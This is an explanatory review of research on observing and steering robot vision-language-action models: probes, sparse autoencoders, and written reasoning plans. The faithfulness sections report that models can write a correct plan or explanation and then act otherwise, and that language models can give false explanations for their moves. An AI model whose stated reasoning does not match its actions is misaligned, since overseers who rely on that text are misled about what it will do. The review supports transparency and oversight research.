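*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, March 2026) trained linear probes on OpenVLA, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5. The probes explained 81% to 100% of the variation in the gripper's position, which a bystander can already see. They were worse at predicting the movement the model was about to make, especially in models trained on real robots.

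The researchers also used probes to steer π0.5. Suppose a probe predicts that the arm will lift a bowl 15 centimetres and the user wants at most 10. The method adds the smallest change to the activations that brings the reading down to the limit:

$$u=(\xi_{\max}-\hat{\xi})\,\frac{W}{\lVert W\rVert^{2}}$$

Here ξ̂ is the probe's reading, ξ_max is the limit and W is the probe's list of weights. If the reading is within the limit, the method changes nothing.

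A real robot arm had to pick up a mug of coffee without putting a finger in the coffee. It took the mug by the handle in 14% of 50 attempts, 46% when the instruction asked for this, and 74% with steering. In another test, it could put either a banana or a metal fork in a blender. It picked the banana 52% of the time by itself, 40% when the instruction was more explicit, and every time with steering. The test ended once the robot had picked up an object, so it doesn't show whether the robot would have finished the task.

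These choices concern how a movement will end, so the probes may detect something the model determines in advance. Buurmeijer and colleagues don't report how early a probe could predict the grasp. That information would be more useful to a bystander than the steering.

### Features without words

While probes require someone to choose the features beforehand, Lin and colleagues' dictionaries for the chess network produced thousands of features without that step. *Sparse autoencoders* do the same for robot models, but someone then has to work out what each feature means.

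Researchers can label a feature in a language model by converting it directly into the words it makes more likely, or by reading the passages of text in which it is active. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* why neither method works well for robot models. These models output movements, so their features don't correspond to words and are active during stretches of motion instead of passages of text. A single movement also means little by itself. An action such as "grasping the bowl" becomes recognisable only after many correct steps, so testing a label requires running the robot.

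In May 2026, they proposed tying features to physical events. Their program approximates the gripper's path closely with as few straight lines as possible and treats the points where the lines meet as turning points. It groups turning points with similar camera views, robot positions and task progress. The groups correspond to events such as reaching, grasping and releasing. The program then ranks features by how sharply they switch on, switch off or spike at these events. It misses events that don't change the gripper's path, such as an object slipping.

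The researchers tested the rankings by setting one top-ranked feature at a time to zero. In OpenVLA, this lowered the success rate from 68.0% to 48.8%. Zeroing features chosen for high average activity lowered it only to about 64%, and zeroing random features had no effect. The ranking was useful for OpenVLA but added little for π0.5, where zeroing almost any feature in the vision-language part made little difference, and zeroing either a highly ranked or a highly active feature in the action expert usually cut the success rate to zero.

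Even the features that mattered were hard to interpret. Removing one harmed other tasks about as much as the task it came from, so it probably served movement in general. Strengthening a single feature made π0.5 lift a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher and still succeed in all 30 trials, but the researchers had picked that feature at random. Jin and colleagues can label a group of events with a phrase such as "release", but they acknowledge that the meaning of individual features is still unclear.

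### Robots that write down what they will do

A model can also produce the words itself. *RT-H* (2024) describes a robot that first predicts a "language motion", a short phrase such as "move arm forward", from its camera image and task. The same network then predicts the exact movement from the phrase, the image and the task. A person can replace a wrong phrase, and the robot can learn from such corrections.

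A language motion covers only the immediate movement. *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) trains a model to write more before it acts, including the task's steps and the current one. To test whether people could correct this text, the researchers used their hardest tasks, such as putting a mushroom in a cup, on which the robot had succeeded 32% of the time. A person could interrupt once per attempt and say in ordinary language what was wrong. ChatGPT rewrote the robot's reasoning to match, and the robot used the new text for the next five steps. The paper reports that this raised success by 48%.

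The correction is useful only if the person spots the problem in time, and the robot is slower because it writes before moving. Newer designs try to reduce this delay. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) cites several models that reason in latent form, including one whose latent plan can be put into words. People can't read or correct latent reasoning unless the model translates it into text, and the translation then needs checking too.

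*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) argues that longer or more explicit reasoning doesn't help a robot by itself. The reasoning text has to be reliable and relevant to the action, and it works best when it shapes what the network learns. The paper's model, ERVLA, uses "reasoning dropout", which leaves the text out of part of the training. This may well improve control, but a network that has learned to act without the text has less need to follow it, so the text becomes weaker evidence of what the robot will do.

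### Whether the written plan determines the action

Nagar and Tan found that language models can play a good move while writing a false explanation for it. A robot can also write a correct plan and then make the wrong movement. In an example from *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the robot correctly writes that it needs to pick up the soup, then grasps the cream cheese. On one set of familiar tasks, the model's written plans were always right, and most failures came from movements that didn't carry them out. Wu and colleagues call this a lack of faithfulness. A bystander who relied on the written plan would predict the wrong movement, whether or not the text played a part in choosing it.

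*Fast ECoT* (2025) tests the text's influence more directly. The researchers stopped the reasoning partway, made the model act at once, and measured how far the action differed from the one it would have chosen after finishing. A large difference suggests that the missing text mattered. Removing all the reasoning changed the action only slightly. The researchers think this is because their model started out as OpenVLA, which had learned to act without reasoning. The differences were larger at some later stopping points, but these are harder to interpret because half-finished reasoning might confuse the model.

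By contrast, the 2024 correction experiment shows that the robot's text can influence its actions, because the robot did better after someone rewrote the text. But that person made the corrections when the robot was failing and added information to the text, so the experiment doesn't show that the robot's own text determines its actions when nobody intervenes.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves a policy's actions from reasoning that reflects how it chose them. They compared Alpamayo, a driving model that explains its decisions in writing, before and after its developers trained it further with reinforcement learning. An annotator judged the explanations for 200 scenes. After this training, the model often predicted the car's path better even where its explanation was no better, and sometimes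 where the explanation was worse. The results varied between kinds of scene, and Foutter and colleagues call the link between explanation quality and path prediction inconclusive.

They then trained a driving model with a critic called Pinocchio, which rewards consistency at each stage. The description has to fit the scene, the justification has to fit the description, the chosen manoeuvre has to fit the justification, and the car's path has to fit both. The resulting model scored 4% higher on their measure of faithfulness than the best existing method, and 18% higher than a model trained on driving error alone.

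Consistency is necessary for the text to determine the action but doesn't prove that it does. As Foutter and colleagues point out, a model could write a consistent explanation and compute the path without using it. They also edited unusual events into or out of images. If a car changes lanes because of a fallen tree, for example, it should stay in its lane when the tree is edited out. Their model responded 1.6 times as much to such changes as a leading policy did. This is a good test of whether the event given as the reason affects the car's path, but the explanation and the path could both respond to the tree without either affecting the other. To test whether the text affects the path, researchers would have to keep the image the same and change the text, for example from "keep lane" to "turn right", and see whether the car turned.

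Wu and colleagues make the robot's movements match its text. Their system writes the next step of the plan, generates several possible action sequences and simulates each one. A separate vision-language model then picks the sequence whose outcome best fits the text, and the robot carries it out. This raised success by 8% on familiar tasks and by up to 15% over earlier methods on tasks that combined skills in new ways.

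With this addition, the robot meets Bush and colleagues' definition of planning, because it simulates several sequences before it chooses one. Changing the written step can also change which sequence the system picks. But the check is only as good as the simulator and the model that judges the outcomes. In the simulated tests, the system could try each sequence in a copy of the robot's own environment, which a robot in a real kitchen doesn't have.
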